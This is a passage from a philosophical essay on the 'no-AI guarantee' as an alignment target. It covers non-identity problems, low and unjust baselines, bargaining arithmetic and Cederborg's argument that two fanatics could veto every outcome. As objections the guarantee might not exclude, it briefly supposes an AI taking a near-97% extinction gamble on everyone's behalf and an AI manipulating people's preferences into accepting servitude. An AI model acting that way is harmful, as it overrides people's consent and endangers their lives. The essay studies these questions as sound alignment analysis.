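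Letting each party supply their own probabilities may prevent any agreement. If Ada is 90% sure that she would have had the 60 units, her expected baseline is 56. If Ben is equally sure that he would have had them, his is also 56, and together they need 112 units, but there are only 100. The permitted set is empty whenever both are more than 75% confident. Dalrymple's plan to accept differing models from all stakeholders would have to deal with such disagreements. Extrapolation would correct Ada and Ben if there were objective chances for them to learn, but if there are none, they could know everything and still disagree.

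They also could not test their models by comparing predictions with what actually happened. Hájek notes that we can eventually check most predictions this way. A forecasting model might correctly predict real elections and harvests, but that would be only indirect evidence that it was right about a world in which a treaty had kept advanced AI from existing for sixty years.

Ada and Ben could bargain over p, but that bargain would need a disagreement point of its own. The no-AI world cannot provide it, because they need p to work out how good that world would be for each of them. They would have to start from something else, such as equal odds or an arbitrator's decision, and whoever chose that starting point would already have influenced how they divide the units.

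## Whom the guarantee covers

The no-AI guarantee compares how a person fares in two histories, so it works only for someone who exists in both. Ada and Ben do, because they are already adults when the histories diverge. Many of the other people an AI would affect exist in only one, as do AI systems themselves.

### People who exist in both histories

The comparison is easiest for people who were alive or in the womb at the point of divergence and are still alive when the AI starts work. Each has one life in the no-AI world and one with the AI. One of these lives may be shorter, as with Ruth's brother, who would have died in 2024 under the 2015 ban, but the two can still be compared as wholes. Derek Parfit (2017) says in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* that being dead is not a way of being badly off. Killing harms people because the rest of their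 lives would have been good for them.

People who die between the divergence and the launch also exist in both histories, and they can make a strict guarantee impossible to meet. Suppose that in 2025 an AI-guided weapon killed a man who would have lived until 2060 under the 2015 ban. Nothing an AI does later can give him those 35 years, so every feasible outcome leaves him below his baseline, and the permitted set is empty if he counts as a party.

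Designers can avoid this by leaving out the dead, but then a developer whose early systems killed people would face fewer claims than one whose systems injured people. Designers could instead count only what the AI can still affect, such as whether it respects a dead person's wishes.

### The non-identity problem

Most people conceived after the divergence exist in only one of the histories, because even a second's delay in conception would probably produce a different child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes Parfit asking how many of us could truly claim we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

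In one of Parfit's cases, Clare can conceive a child now who will die of a disease at forty, or wait two months and conceive one who will live to eighty. Most people think she should wait. But if she doesn't wait, she has not made things worse for her child, because waiting would have produced somebody else. Parfit called this the *non-identity problem*. It also arises on a larger scale. If a community chooses a cheap energy policy and the resulting floods kill people centuries later, its choice was not worse for those people, since they would never have existed if it had chosen differently.

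The same reasoning excludes people from the no-AI guarantee. Suppose a couple conceive a son, Dan, in 2018. Under the 2015 ban, they would have had a daughter, Cleo, instead. An AI program takes over Dan's father's job and Dan grows up poor, but he cannot say he would have been better off in the no-AI world, because he would not have existed in it. The descendants of enslaved people face this objection when they claim reparations, since those particular descendants would almost certainly not exist without slavery.

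### Whether existing can be better than never existing

Dan's claim depends partly on whether existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two philosophers who accept that choices like Clare's are not wrong. David Heyd denies that the comparison makes sense, even for a life of misery. If he is right, the no-AI guarantee sets no limit on how badly the AI may treat Dan. David Boonin leaves open whether the comparison makes sense. He defends such choices only when the resulting life is no worse than no life at all, so a designer who followed him would owe Dan a life worth living.

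Parfit considers an argument that existing cannot benefit anyone. It assumes that an outcome benefits us only if the alternative would have been worse for us. If we had never existed, there would have been nobody for whom that was worse. Parfit rejects the assumption and argues that friendship and a happy life are good in themselves, whatever the alternative.

Parfit supports this with the case of Sam, who will either have fifty years of suffering or never exist. If Sam already existed, filling his life with suffering would be bad for him. Parfit sees no reason why creating him to live that same life should be less bad. And if a wretched life can be bad for someone even though never existing would not have been better for them, a happy life can be good for someone in the same way.

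This gives Dan's life a value but gives him no position in the no-AI world, so he cannot be at or below his baseline. Under Parfit's *Wide Principle*, an outcome is in one way worse if it benefits the people in it less than another outcome would have benefited the people in that one, even if they are different people. If Dan gets 30 units where Cleo would have had 40, that counts against the outcome. But other considerations can outweigh it, so the principle does not guarantee Dan anything.

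### People who will never exist

Cleo would have 40 units in the no-AI world but will never exist in the actual one. If designers count her as a party and treat never existing as zero units, every outcome leaves her 40 units below her baseline, so no outcome is permitted.

Economists met this difficulty in models where parents decide how many children to have. *Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth* (Golosov, Jones and Tertilt, 2006) gives an example in which two people consume one unit each in one allocation, while in the other only one person is born and consumes two. A Pareto comparison requires comparing how well off each person is in both allocations, but one of them doesn't exist in the second. The paper proposes two replacements for Pareto efficiency. *P-efficiency* assigns utilities to everyone who might be born, even in outcomes where they are not. *A-efficiency* makes comparisons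 only among people who are born. As Schoonbroodt and Tertilt (2012) put it, an allocation is A-efficient if no feasible alternative makes someone alive in both better off and nobody alive in both worse off.

If the guarantee followed P-efficiency, Cleo could rule out every outcome. If it followed A-efficiency, it would ignore both her and Dan, and an AI could enrich the people the guarantee covers by preventing births. In the economists' example, one person with two units would count as an improvement over two people with one each, unless that one person preferred to have company. Parfit imagines that everyone chooses to live for a thousand years in a way that leaves them unable to have children, so human history ends with them. He thinks this would be wrong and very much worse than humanity's survival. An A-efficient guarantee would allow an AI to bring it about if everyone then alive preferred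 it.

In practice, many people would object because they want children or want humanity to continue. Golosov and colleagues also rely on such preferences. Under A-efficiency, an additional child has value only through the relatives and others who care. Similarly, Ada might rank an outcome below the no-AI world because her grandchildren would live badly, even though she would have different grandchildren in the two worlds. Such preferences probably protect grandchildren better than people born five centuries from now.

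### What people without a baseline could be owed

Designers who want to protect future people directly need another standard. They could set a threshold higher than a life barely worth living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bonnie Steinbock's "decent minimum", which requires a reasonable promise of things that make human lives good, such as pleasure, learning and relationships. Where to set this threshold is unclear. Parfit also objected to similar rights-based accounts, arguing that people who are glad to be alive may in effect waive the right not to have been born into such a life.

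His objection has less force when an AI can improve someone's life after conception. Dan would not exist if nobody had built the AI systems of the late 2010s, but an AI could treat him better at twelve without replacing him with somebody else.

Designers could also compare whoever fits the same description in each history, an approach that Caspar Hare and Jeffrey Reiman have defended. "The couple's first child" refers to Dan in one history and Cleo in the other, so the couple's first child is worse off if Dan has less than Cleo would have had. Parfit had already considered this approach in the 1980s and set it aside because no familiar moral principle implies, from such a claim, that anyone has acted wrongly. Dan also fits many descriptions. He may be the youngest pupil in his school, or later the mayor of his town, and each description could give him a different baseline. If the couple would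 have had no children without AI, their first child has no counterpart.

Comparing whole generations avoids having to match individuals. The AI could ensure, for example, that the poorest tenth of people born in 2018 do at least as well as the poorest tenth born that year in the no-AI world. This works even if the two generations differ in size. Parfit considered a similar simplification for public policy. *Climate change, non-identity and moral ontology* (2020) quotes him asking whether we should pretend that a policy can be against the interests of people in the further future.

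To see how much the standard matters, suppose that Ada, Ben and Dan have 150 units to divide, and each person's utility equals the units they receive. Ada and Ben would each have had 40 without AI. Suppose also that 10 units are just enough for a life worth living, and 25 for a decent minimum. The table uses each minimum as Dan's baseline in the direct bargain, except in the first row, where he is not a party to the bargain.

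| What Dan is owed | His minimum | His share | Ada's and Ben's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 75 each |
| A life worth living | 10 | 30 | 60 each |
| A decent minimum | 25 | 40 | 55 each |
| What Cleo would have had | 40 | 50 | 50 each |

A low minimum therefore weakens Dan's protection against the worst outcomes and also reduces his share when there is plenty to divide. Comparison by generation seems the best choice for people like him, because it doesn't put them at a disadvantage for having been born after the divergence. But it protects positions in a distribution, so any particular person could still end up near the bottom.

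### How the point of divergence changes the numbers

The earlier the histories diverge, the more living people have no baseline. INED's *All countries*, a table of UN projections published by France's national demographic institute, gives a 2026 world population of 8.3 billion and a birth rate of 16.0 per 1,000, which works out to about 133 million births a year. The table below estimates how many people would lack a baseline if the AI started work at the end of 2026.

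| Point of divergence | Living people without a baseline | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | 33 million | 0.4% |
| Start of 2023 | 430 million | 5% |
| Start of 2015 | 1.5 billion | 18% |
| About 1960 | 7.4 billion | 89% |

The first three rows use the 2026 birth rate for every year, ignore deaths, and leave out births in the first nine months after the divergence, since those children had already been conceived. The last row comes from INED's estimate that 10.6% of people are 65 or older. All four rows assume that the change affects conceptions everywhere at once. It would actually take some time to spread, but Parfit notes that such effects do not fade with distance like ripples in a pool.

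Each year of delay in the launch also leaves out about 130 million more people at current birth rates. A ban in 2015 gives Ruth her highest baseline, but it leaves almost every child under eleven without one. Designers could give each of these children a separate no-AI world that diverges just after the child's conception, so Dan's would begin in 2018. But the parties would then judge outcomes against different histories, and there might not be enough resources to give all of them what they would have had in their own no-AI worlds.

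### Existing humans, animals and AI systems

Yudkowsky would have an AI extrapolate only the wishes of existing humans. He thinks this is a *Schelling point*, an option obvious enough for people to settle on without negotiating, and it includes everyone who might otherwise withdraw their support or fight over the AI. It leaves out the dead, who cannot protest, but the AI could still consult them if a large enough majority of the living would want that on reflection. Young children and uncontacted tribes have no power either, but he includes them, partly because they will be present in the future the AI shapes.

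The AI will also affect people who are not yet born. Under this rule, a baby born the day before the launch has a say, but one born the day after has none. Yudkowsky could reply that nobody can list the people who will be born, because who they are depends on what the AI does. That is a good reason to leave them out of the bargain, but not to deny them any minimum standard.

Animals alive at the point of divergence exist in both histories, so the guarantee could cover them if they counted as parties. Yudkowsky would leave them out because designers might be wrong about animals' moral importance, and extrapolated animals might have preferences that people would regret including. People who do not care about animals might also think it unfair to give animals a say. He expects human wishes to protect animals anyway, since few people would gain much from hurting them and a small minority who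 strongly objected could prevent it. Making animals parties would also protect many of them only briefly. Chickens raised for meat live only weeks, so designers would soon have to compare generations of chickens rather than individuals.

AI systems that exist only because somebody built advanced AI have no position in the no-AI world. Unlike Dan, they also have no counterparts there, so comparing roles or generations cannot help them. They would need a minimum standard of their own, or humans who cared about them.

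Yudkowsky considers a case in which 90% of people, even after extrapolation, would accept a world where they had rights but could create artificial people and hurt them. He suggests approving or rejecting the result according to the extrapolated wishes of those who contributed to the project. If it were rejected, the AI would try again without the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would disregard others if given unchecked power. If the second result were also rejected, the AI would shut down.

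The no-AI guarantee could also protect these artificial people, since nobody can hurt them in a world where they do not exist. The guarantee would exclude an outcome in which they suffer if any human party cared enough to rank it below the no-AI baseline, but would otherwise allow it.

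## Whether the guarantee protects people too little

Unlike an artificial person, Ada has a position in the no-AI world, but a guarantee that she will be no worse off than that may be worth little. Her life without AI might be short and hard, partly because other people have wronged her. The guarantee also gives her no claim to anything an AI creates beyond that minimum. Designers could address one of these three complaints without addressing the other two.

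### How people would fare without advanced AI

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a world without superintelligence is not a safe baseline. About 170,000 people die every day, and he estimates that people now alive have roughly 40 years left on average. He also expects the background risk of a global catastrophe to rise as other powerful technologies appear.

Poverty would persist too. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report 2024* counted almost 700 million people living on less than $2.15 a day, about 8.5% of humanity, and projected that 7.3% would still be that poor in 2030. In 2025 the Bank raised its poverty line to $3 a day, which put the number at about 800 million.

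Estimates of catastrophic risk from causes other than AI vary widely. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gives engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of destroying humanity's long-term potential within a century, and nuclear war and climate change about 1 in 1,000 each. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median expert gave 8%.

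Ageing lowers the baseline far more than any of these risks. If Ord's pandemic would kill everyone, and its 1 in 30 chance were spread evenly over the century, the risk would take about three months off an average remaining life of 40 years.

Keeping AI from being built could have drawbacks beyond the burden of enforcement. Bostrom lists a recession and fiercer conflict over limited resources among the possible effects of a pause in AI development.

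An AI that could cure ageing would therefore satisfy the guarantee even if it let a woman die at 80, provided she would also have died at 80 without advanced AI. Someone might reply that 80 years is a full life. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

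The guarantee also sets the lowest minimum for the people who would have had least without advanced AI. Bostrom notes that life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. Poor countries have younger populations, so the gap is smaller, but still exists, if we count the years that people now alive have left. Many theories of social welfare, by contrast, give extra weight to the worst-off.

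### Gambling from a low baseline

A low baseline is especially dangerous if the guarantee is *ex ante*, comparing only what people can expect with AI and without it. Bostrom's simplest model illustrates the problem, although he built it to study whether to launch a superintelligence. He supposes that a successful launch would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy when

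(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If people cared only about their expected years of life, an AI bound by an ex ante guarantee could take a similar gamble on their behalf.

The guarantee must hold for each person, so the limit on risk depends on whoever has the most to lose. A 25-year-old with 55 years left would gain from the gamble at any risk below 96%. If success added only 20 years to each life, her limit would fall to 27%, and the AI would have to keep to it even though an 80-year-old with nine years left would gain at any risk up to 69%.

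Most people are more cautious than this. Bostrom remarks that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. If the model uses the degree of caution he takes from health economics and is otherwise unchanged, the 97% limit falls only to about 93%.

On the LessWrong page for *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic objected that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he was isolating one element of a complicated question and would not endorse the paper's standpoint all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nevertheless reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

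A guarantee based on people's own preferences would cover more than life expectancy. Someone who wanted humanity to continue, or her children to grow up, would reject most of these gambles. A designer could also forbid them outright, without relying on such preferences, by requiring every life to turn out at least as well as its expected baseline. Anyone a gamble killed early would fall short of that.

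A bad baseline can also make people accept bad terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Thomas Hobbes, who thought life without government so dangerous that people should hand their rights to a sovereign for the sake of peace. If the alternative is bad enough, the same reasoning can justify totalitarianism. An AI that ruled people harshly would likewise pass the test if their lives would have been even worse without advanced AI.

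In the comments on *A list of core AI safety problems*, Cederborg shows how a low baseline could expose people whom the guarantee doesn't cover. In the example, only Bob and Dave are parties to the bargain. Bob regards half of humanity as heretics and wants the AI to hurt them, while Dave wants people's lives to be as good as possible on average. Both can gain if the AI makes the heretics' lives much worse and everyone else's much better.

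Suppose, for example, that lives would average 20 without superintelligence and that the AI can raise nobody above 100. Dave would then accept 100 for the others and −50 for the heretics, because the average of 25 would exceed 20. If lives would average 60 without superintelligence, he would refuse any outcome that left the heretics below 20. Counting the heretics as parties would give each of them a minimum too, but only as good as their life in the no-AI world.

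### Injustice in the baseline

*Providing for Rights* (Hubin and Lambeth 1988) describes a slave owner who is horribly cruel, though less so than the only other owner in the area. If he were not there, the other would own all his slaves, so he doesn't make them worse off than they would be without him. Hubin and Lambeth offer this as an objection to Gauthier's proviso, but it also applies to the no-AI guarantee. The guarantee doesn't assure freedom to someone who would have been a slave without AI, and an AI that moved her to a slightly kinder owner would have improved her position.

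The guarantee protects her owner too. If an AI freed her, he would fall below his baseline unless it compensated him. Britain set a precedent in 1833, when Parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of the colonies. It set aside £20 million to compensate the owners and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved.

Few cases are so clear, but present holdings everywhere are partly the result of conquest, theft and discrimination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Charles Mills and Carole Pateman used the idea of a social contract, contrary to its usual purpose, to explain how some people had in effect agreed to maintain white supremacy and male dominance over others. A hypothetical bargain among everyone would be more inclusive, but with a no-AI baseline it would start from positions that such arrangements had shaped.

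Luck shapes those positions as well. In *Liberties, Not Rights*, Torek (1994) considers a simple world imagined by Buchanan, where a fixed quantity of some scarce good falls on each of two people. Gauthier would let each keep what fell on them. Torek asks why it should matter whom the good happened to fall on. Under the no-AI baseline, we can ask the same question about a country that happens to sit on an oil field.

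Rawls raised a related problem in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) with the phrase "to each according to his threat advantage". He was criticising R. B. Braithwaite, who had used game theory to divide playing time between two neighbours, Matthew, a trumpeter, and Luke, a pianist. Each spoils the other's music when both play at once, but Matthew prefers that to silence, while Luke prefers silence. Braithwaite's solution gave Matthew 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's, because Matthew would mind less if they failed to agree and both played at once. Rawls objected that a theory of bargaining can't tell us what is just if it takes people's circumstances and preferences as given.

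A no-AI baseline answers only the part of this objection that concerns threats made with AI. Matthew still has his trumpet and landlords can still evict tenants, so anyone who would have profited from these advantages without AI is guaranteed a higher minimum because of them.

### Dividing 1,000 units

Suppose an AI creates enough wealth for Ada and Ben to divide 1,000 units, and that without AI Ada would have had 1 unit and Ben 10. Each person's utility again equals the units they receive. In the direct bargain, which measures gains from the no-AI world, Ada gets

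(1,000 + 1 − 10) / 2 = 495.5

and Ben gets 504.5. His position without AI was ten times hers, but he ends up with less than 2% more.

Now suppose the no-AI world only rules out some outcomes, and Ben chooses among the rest. He can take 999 units and leave Ada with 1, which is what she would have had without AI. The guarantee permits both divisions.

| Rule | Ada's units | Ben's units | Ada's units if she would also have had 10 without AI |
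|---|---|---|---|
| Direct or confined-dictator bargain | 495.5 | 504.5 | 500 |
| Filter, then an even split | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Filter, then everyone's no-AI position grows in proportion | 90.9 | 909.1 | 500 |
| Filter, then Ada chooses | 990 | 10 | 990 |
| Filter, then Ben chooses | 1 | 999 | 10 |

Ada's protection therefore depends mainly on the rule that the designers combine with the guarantee. The last column shows that her baseline matters most under the rules that give her the least. Raising it from 1 to 10 adds only 4.5 units to her share in the direct bargain but multiplies it by ten when Ben chooses. Proportional growth would preserve the original inequality at a much higher level of wealth, though it might sound neutral.

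The near-equality of the direct bargain also depends on how people value what they receive. Suppose each doubling of someone's units adds the same amount to their utility, so that utility is the logarithm of units. The product to maximise becomes

ln(x) × ln((1,000 − x) / 10)

where x is Ada's share. It peaks at about 405, leaving Ben with 595. Ada gains a great deal from her first few units, so the Nash solution lets Ben have more of the rest. A poor person who badly needs a little can come out of this bargain with less than a rich one, even when AI has made both of them far richer than before.

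People's concern for others can reduce their shares much further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Susan Dimock's worry that a bargain which counts such concern could exploit it. The danger is greatest for women, since most cultures train girls to put other people's well-being before their own. Go back to utility measured in units, but suppose that Ada now values each unit Ben receives half as much as one of her own. Her utility from receiving x units is x + (1,000 − x)/2, and from the no-AI world it is 1 + 10/2 = 6. The direct bargain then maximises

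(494 + x/2) × (990 − x)

which peaks at x = 1. Ada gets 1 unit and Ben gets 999, the same division that Ben would have chosen for himself. By her own lights she has done very well, because her utility rises from 6 to 500.5. If her generosity is freely held, one could defend the result. If she learned as a child that her own wants count for less, the bargain turns that training into 494.5 units for Ben.

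### The parallel with property

Philosophers have had much the same argument about private property. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick defended a version of Locke's proviso. He held that people may claim unowned things, but gain no permanent right to them if this leaves others who can no longer use them worse off than if the things had stayed open to everyone. Nobody may claim the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. But a medical researcher who synthesises a new drug may set his own terms for selling it, because the sick would have been no better off without him.

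A company that builds an AI could see itself as the researcher, because it has made something new and people who don't benefit from it are no worse off than if nobody had built it. Nozick conceded that his baseline is low. He thought private property makes societies so much more productive that the proviso would hardly ever be violated, except in a catastrophe. Similarly, a guarantee based on the no-AI baseline would rarely be violated if AI made the world vastly richer.

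G. A. Cohen, in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995), objected that Nozick compares private ownership with only one alternative. His example, with invented numbers, goes roughly as follows. Ada and Ben each harvest 10 sacks of grain from land that anyone may use. Ben encloses all the land, organises the work more efficiently, pays Ada 11 sacks and keeps 30. This satisfies Nozick's proviso, since Ada has one sack more than before. But if she could have organised the work equally well, she might have enclosed the land first and had the 30 sacks herself. They might also have owned the land jointly, so that neither could use it without the other's agreement, and divided the 41 sacks evenly. Cohen adds that Ada now has to take orders from Ben, a loss the comparison leaves out.

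The corresponding objection to the no-AI guarantee is that it compares an outcome with only one of the ways history could have gone. An international body might have built the same AI and divided the benefits equally, or a different company might have built it. A person who receives slightly more than she would have had without advanced AI can reasonably ask why the comparison leaves out those histories.

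This objection is much stronger against the bare filter than against the direct bargain. Under joint ownership, neither Ada nor Ben could use any of the 1,000 units without the other's consent, so the disagreement point would be (0, 0) and each would get 500. The direct bargain from (1, 10) gives Ada only 4.5 units less. When a designer shares out the gains in this way and the gains are large, Cohen's baseline and the no-AI baseline give almost the same division. The divisions differ more when one person would already have had a large part of the total without AI.

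Torek identifies another gap in arguments of this kind. In Gauthier's example, a woman fences off part of a shared island and farms it so well that everyone is better off than before. Gauthier concludes that the others must respect her exclusive right to the part she fenced. Torek replies that taking some of her produce would also leave her no worse off if the taker compensated her for her labour and for the plans she had for the produce. So showing that no one is worse off does not establish that she owns the land.

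The same reasoning counts against a developer who claims all the gains from AI because everyone else has reached the no-AI minimum. Meeting the guarantee shows that nobody has lost by its standard, but not who should own the surplus. Torek also distinguishes *full compensation*, which leaves a person without a net loss, from *market compensation*, which is the price she could have held out for. The guarantee provides only the first kind. Under the guarantee, a company that trained a translation program on Ruth's work would owe her enough to restore her no-AI standard of living, but if it had needed her permission, she could have asked for a share of the profits.

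### Paying the polluter

Eric Posner and David Weisbach defended a similar requirement for international agreements in *Climate Change Justice* (2010). They argued that a climate treaty must leave every state better off by its own judgment, a condition they called *International Paretianism*. They argued for this on practical grounds, because states join treaties voluntarily and a treaty that large emitters reject will not stop the climate from warming. They accepted that rich countries should help poor ones, but preferred other means, such as foreign aid.

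The condition can require victims to pay polluters. Suppose, with invented figures, that warming would cost a rich country 5 units and a poor one 40, and that the rich country could prevent all of it by cutting its emissions at a cost of 15. Without payment, the cuts would leave the rich country 10 units worse off than with no treaty, so the poor country would have to pay it at least 10. A Nash bargain from the no-treaty position would set the payment at 25, which is 10 more than the cuts cost, and leave each country 15 units better off than with no treaty.

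Stephen Gardiner, who debated the question with Weisbach in *Debating Climate Ethics* (2016), objected that this comes close to extortion. The poor country would be paying another state to stop harming it, and poor countries have often done the least to cause the problem.

The extortion objection is weaker against the no-AI guarantee because the baselines differ. Posner and Weisbach start from what happens if negotiations fail, which is that the pollution continues. The counterpart of the no-AI baseline would be a world where nobody had emitted the pollution, and there the poor country would have nothing to pay for. But with that baseline their practical argument no longer applies, because it relies on a state being able to get the no-treaty outcome by refusing to sign, and nobody can get the no-AI world by refusing an AI.

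Their critics' wider complaint does apply to the no-AI guarantee. A treaty that leaves every state better off can leave the existing division of wealth unchanged. "Every state" may also mean every government, so a dictator could judge his country better off while most of its people were worse off. The no-AI guarantee is more demanding on this second point because it applies to each person.

### What a low minimum still rules out

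Defenders of the guarantee can reply that it sets only a minimum and leaves open what a fair share is. A minimum wage law, for example, doesn't imply that everyone who earns more than the minimum gets what they deserve. Designers who adopt the guarantee can add a rule for dividing the gains, and those who reject (1, 999) can choose a rule that excludes it.

Posner and Weisbach's division of labour, in which a treaty solves one problem and aid addresses another, works best for the bounded tasks Dalrymple had in mind. If an AI draws up a one-year plan for supplying clean water, governments can still tax those who gain most from it. But there may be no later institution to correct an unfair division if an AI decides how to use all available resources indefinitely. The designers would then have to build fair shares into the AI from the start.

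Even a very low minimum would exclude some of the worst things an AI could do. Anyone who would have had good years ahead without AI would be worse off if an AI killed everyone, so the guarantee would rule out extinction if it covered just one such person. Whether it ruled out torturing or enslaving someone would depend on what that person's own life would have been like without AI. Most people would be protected, because their lives would have been tolerable.

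Protection against enslavement also depends on how the designers measure well-being. Hubin and Lambeth imagine a Dr Demento, who drugs people into an eight-hour trance at night and makes them work in his laboratory. The drug leaves them fully rested, and they never find out. They are no worse off if well-being consists only of experiences, but almost certainly worse off if it includes getting what they want, since hardly anyone wants to be used this way. Hubin and Lambeth warn that someone could get around the second measure by manipulating what people want. An AI that could persuade people to accept servitude could pass the test unless the designers judged outcomes by the preferences people had before it influenced them.

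The guarantee protects some people very little. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that about 50 million people were in forced labour or forced marriage on any given day in 2021. Many of them might have escaped in a world without AI, but the guarantee would still be met if those who would not have escaped remained in forced labour or forced marriage.

Designers could help them by adding a decent minimum for everyone, whatever each person's life would have been like without AI. In the division of 1,000 units, a minimum of 25 would exclude (1, 999) and still leave Ben with as much as 975. But some conflicts can't be settled with money. Someone might hold others in servitude and value his power over them more than anything an AI could offer. A decent minimum would require freeing them, but that would put him below his own baseline, so no outcome could satisfy both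 the minimum and his guarantee.

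## Whether a few people could block every outcome

If designers add a decent minimum to the no-AI guarantee, someone who values his power over others more than anything an AI could offer causes a deadlock. Cederborg argues that the guarantee leads to deadlock even without that minimum. He thinks that in a population of billions, two people with fairly common moral convictions are enough to leave no permitted outcome.

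If he is right, each of these people has a *veto*, meaning their preferences alone can remove an outcome from the permitted set. Nobody has to cast a veto or even know about it, because the filter applies before bargaining begins. A veto can protect a person's own share, as it does for Ada and Ben, but the vetoes in Cederborg's argument come from external preferences, including preferences about who holds power.

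### Bob and Dave

Cederborg developed the argument in 2025 in the comments on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, where he reused two names from his exchange with Dalrymple. Bob still wants heretics punished, but Dave is now one of the heretics. The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The guarantee permits an outcome only if every party ranks it at least as high as the no-AI world.
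2. A powerful AI that determines the fate of the world either punishes Dave or leaves him unpunished.
3. Bob holds that anything with so much power has a duty to punish heretics such as Dave. He ranks a world run by an AI that neglects this duty below the no-AI world, whatever he gets in return.
4. Dave ranks a world in which an AI punishes him below the no-AI world, whatever he gets in return.
5. Bob and Dave are both parties to the bargain, and both would keep these preferences after extrapolation.
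6. So the permitted set contains no outcome in which a powerful AI determines the fate of the world.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether they are true. Another commenter questioned the third premise, pointing out that heretics go unpunished in the no-AI world too. Cederborg replied that Bob objects to who is in charge, and no unethical AI rules the no-AI world. Bob dreads what Cederborg calls a *Dark Future*, in which bad people gain enough power to choose humanity's path.

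The commenter also took Bob to believe that no amount of good can make up for a single forbidden act. Cederborg says that Bob doesn't need this rule, and may think that people can make up for most wrongs by apologising or writing a large enough cheque. Bob thinks an AI that lets heretics go is unethical, much as we would still call a man a murderer after years of good works.

Cederborg argues that each part of this outlook is common. Many people think that a trained firefighter at a burning house has duties that a passer-by doesn't, or that it is wicked to witness a terrible crime and not call the police when it is safe to do so. Many think worse of a person for getting along with a villain, and many care who holds power, not just how it is used. Some people say that heretics deserve to burn in hell, and presumably at least a few mean it.

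The combination must be much rarer than its parts. Governments already have the power to punish heretics, and people who believe in such punishment mostly put up with governments that don't use it. Bob has to hold an AI to a stricter standard because it would decide the fate of the whole world, and so firmly that no offer could make him relax it. Cederborg accepts that many fanatics would give way when faced with real danger, and that some would abandon their principles for a trivial reward, but his argument needs only one who would not.

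### Demands that more resources cannot meet

When Ada and Ben had 1,000 units to divide instead of 100, the AI could satisfy every version of the guarantee. Extra resources don't help with Bob and Dave because one demands exactly what the other refuses. Giving the AI more options doesn't help either, since every option either includes Dave's punishment or doesn't.

Even a finite aversion to an AI that spares heretics can make Bob reject any number of cakes. The commenter objected that his aversion can't be infinite, since he would accept an AI that did nothing at all if enough heretics suffered in exchange. But suppose that c cakes are worth c/(1 + c) to Bob and that living under an unethical AI lowers his utility by 2. With one cake in the no-AI world, his utility is 0.5. With a million cakes under an unethical AI, it is about −1, and no number of cakes could raise it above −1, because they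 are never worth more than 1 to him. Punishing Dave enough would compensate Bob, but Dave refuses to accept that.

The argument also requires that no punishment be both mild enough for Dave to accept and severe enough to satisfy Bob. If Bob would settle for a public apology, and Dave would apologise in return for a much longer life, an AI could arrange the deal. Cederborg assumes that no such deal exists, and adds that Dave may refuse on principle rather than from fear of being hurt.

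To show that designers have to worry about more than malice like Bob's, Cederborg offers a second pair, Intef and Ahmose, who follow different versions of ancient Egyptian religion. New Kingdom builders reused the stones of a ruined Middle Kingdom temple to build their own, which later also fell into ruin. Intef believes that anyone who can use the stones to rebuild the older temple must do so, and Ahmose believes the same about the newer one.

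Neither man wants to hurt anybody. An AI could easily satisfy either of them alone, and almost everyone else would be content with either temple. But each man would consider an AI unethical if it failed to rebuild his temple, and each prefers the no-AI world to rule by an unethical AI. A copy in new stone would not help, since both men want the original stones used. The AI could rebuild one temple, let it stand for a century, and then rebuild the other, but this would work only if both men accepted that it fulfilled the AI's duty.

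### How much consent the gains from AI can buy

The commenter first replied that large enough gains can win people's consent. In their example, nine heretics and one fanatic each have one cake. An AI can make 20 more cakes, and it can also torture people. A heretic gains one unit of utility from each extra cake he gets and loses one for each unit of torture he suffers. The fanatic gains one unit for each extra cake he gets and for each unit of torture a heretic suffers, but he loses one for each extra cake a heretic gets.

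Everyone is better off if the fanatic gets 11 of the new cakes and each heretic gets one. Each heretic gains 1 unit, while the fanatic gains 11 and loses 9, for a net gain of 2. The commenter concedes that this division isn't especially fair, but prefers it to a random-dictator bargain without the guarantee.

Needing the fanatic's consent limits what the heretics can have. Leaving torture aside, let H be the number of new cakes that the heretics get altogether, and let w be the fanatic's loss for each of them. He can have at most the remaining 20 − H cakes, so the guarantee requires

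20 − H − wH ≥ 0, or H ≤ 20/(1 + w)

In the commenter's example, w is 1, so the nine heretics can get at most 10 cakes between them. The direct bargain, which measures everyone's gains from the no-AI world, gives them 18/(1 + w) cakes. That is 9 cakes here, the same as in the commenter's division.

| Fanatic's loss per cake (w) | Most the nine heretics can get altogether | Each heretic's share in the direct bargain | Fanatic's share in the direct bargain |
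|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 16.4 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.2 | 18.2 |
| 99 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 19.82 |

The fanatic's utility rises by only 2 units in every row, because his additional cakes only compensate him for what the heretics get. His hostility leaves the heretics with almost nothing and makes him no better off by his own standards.

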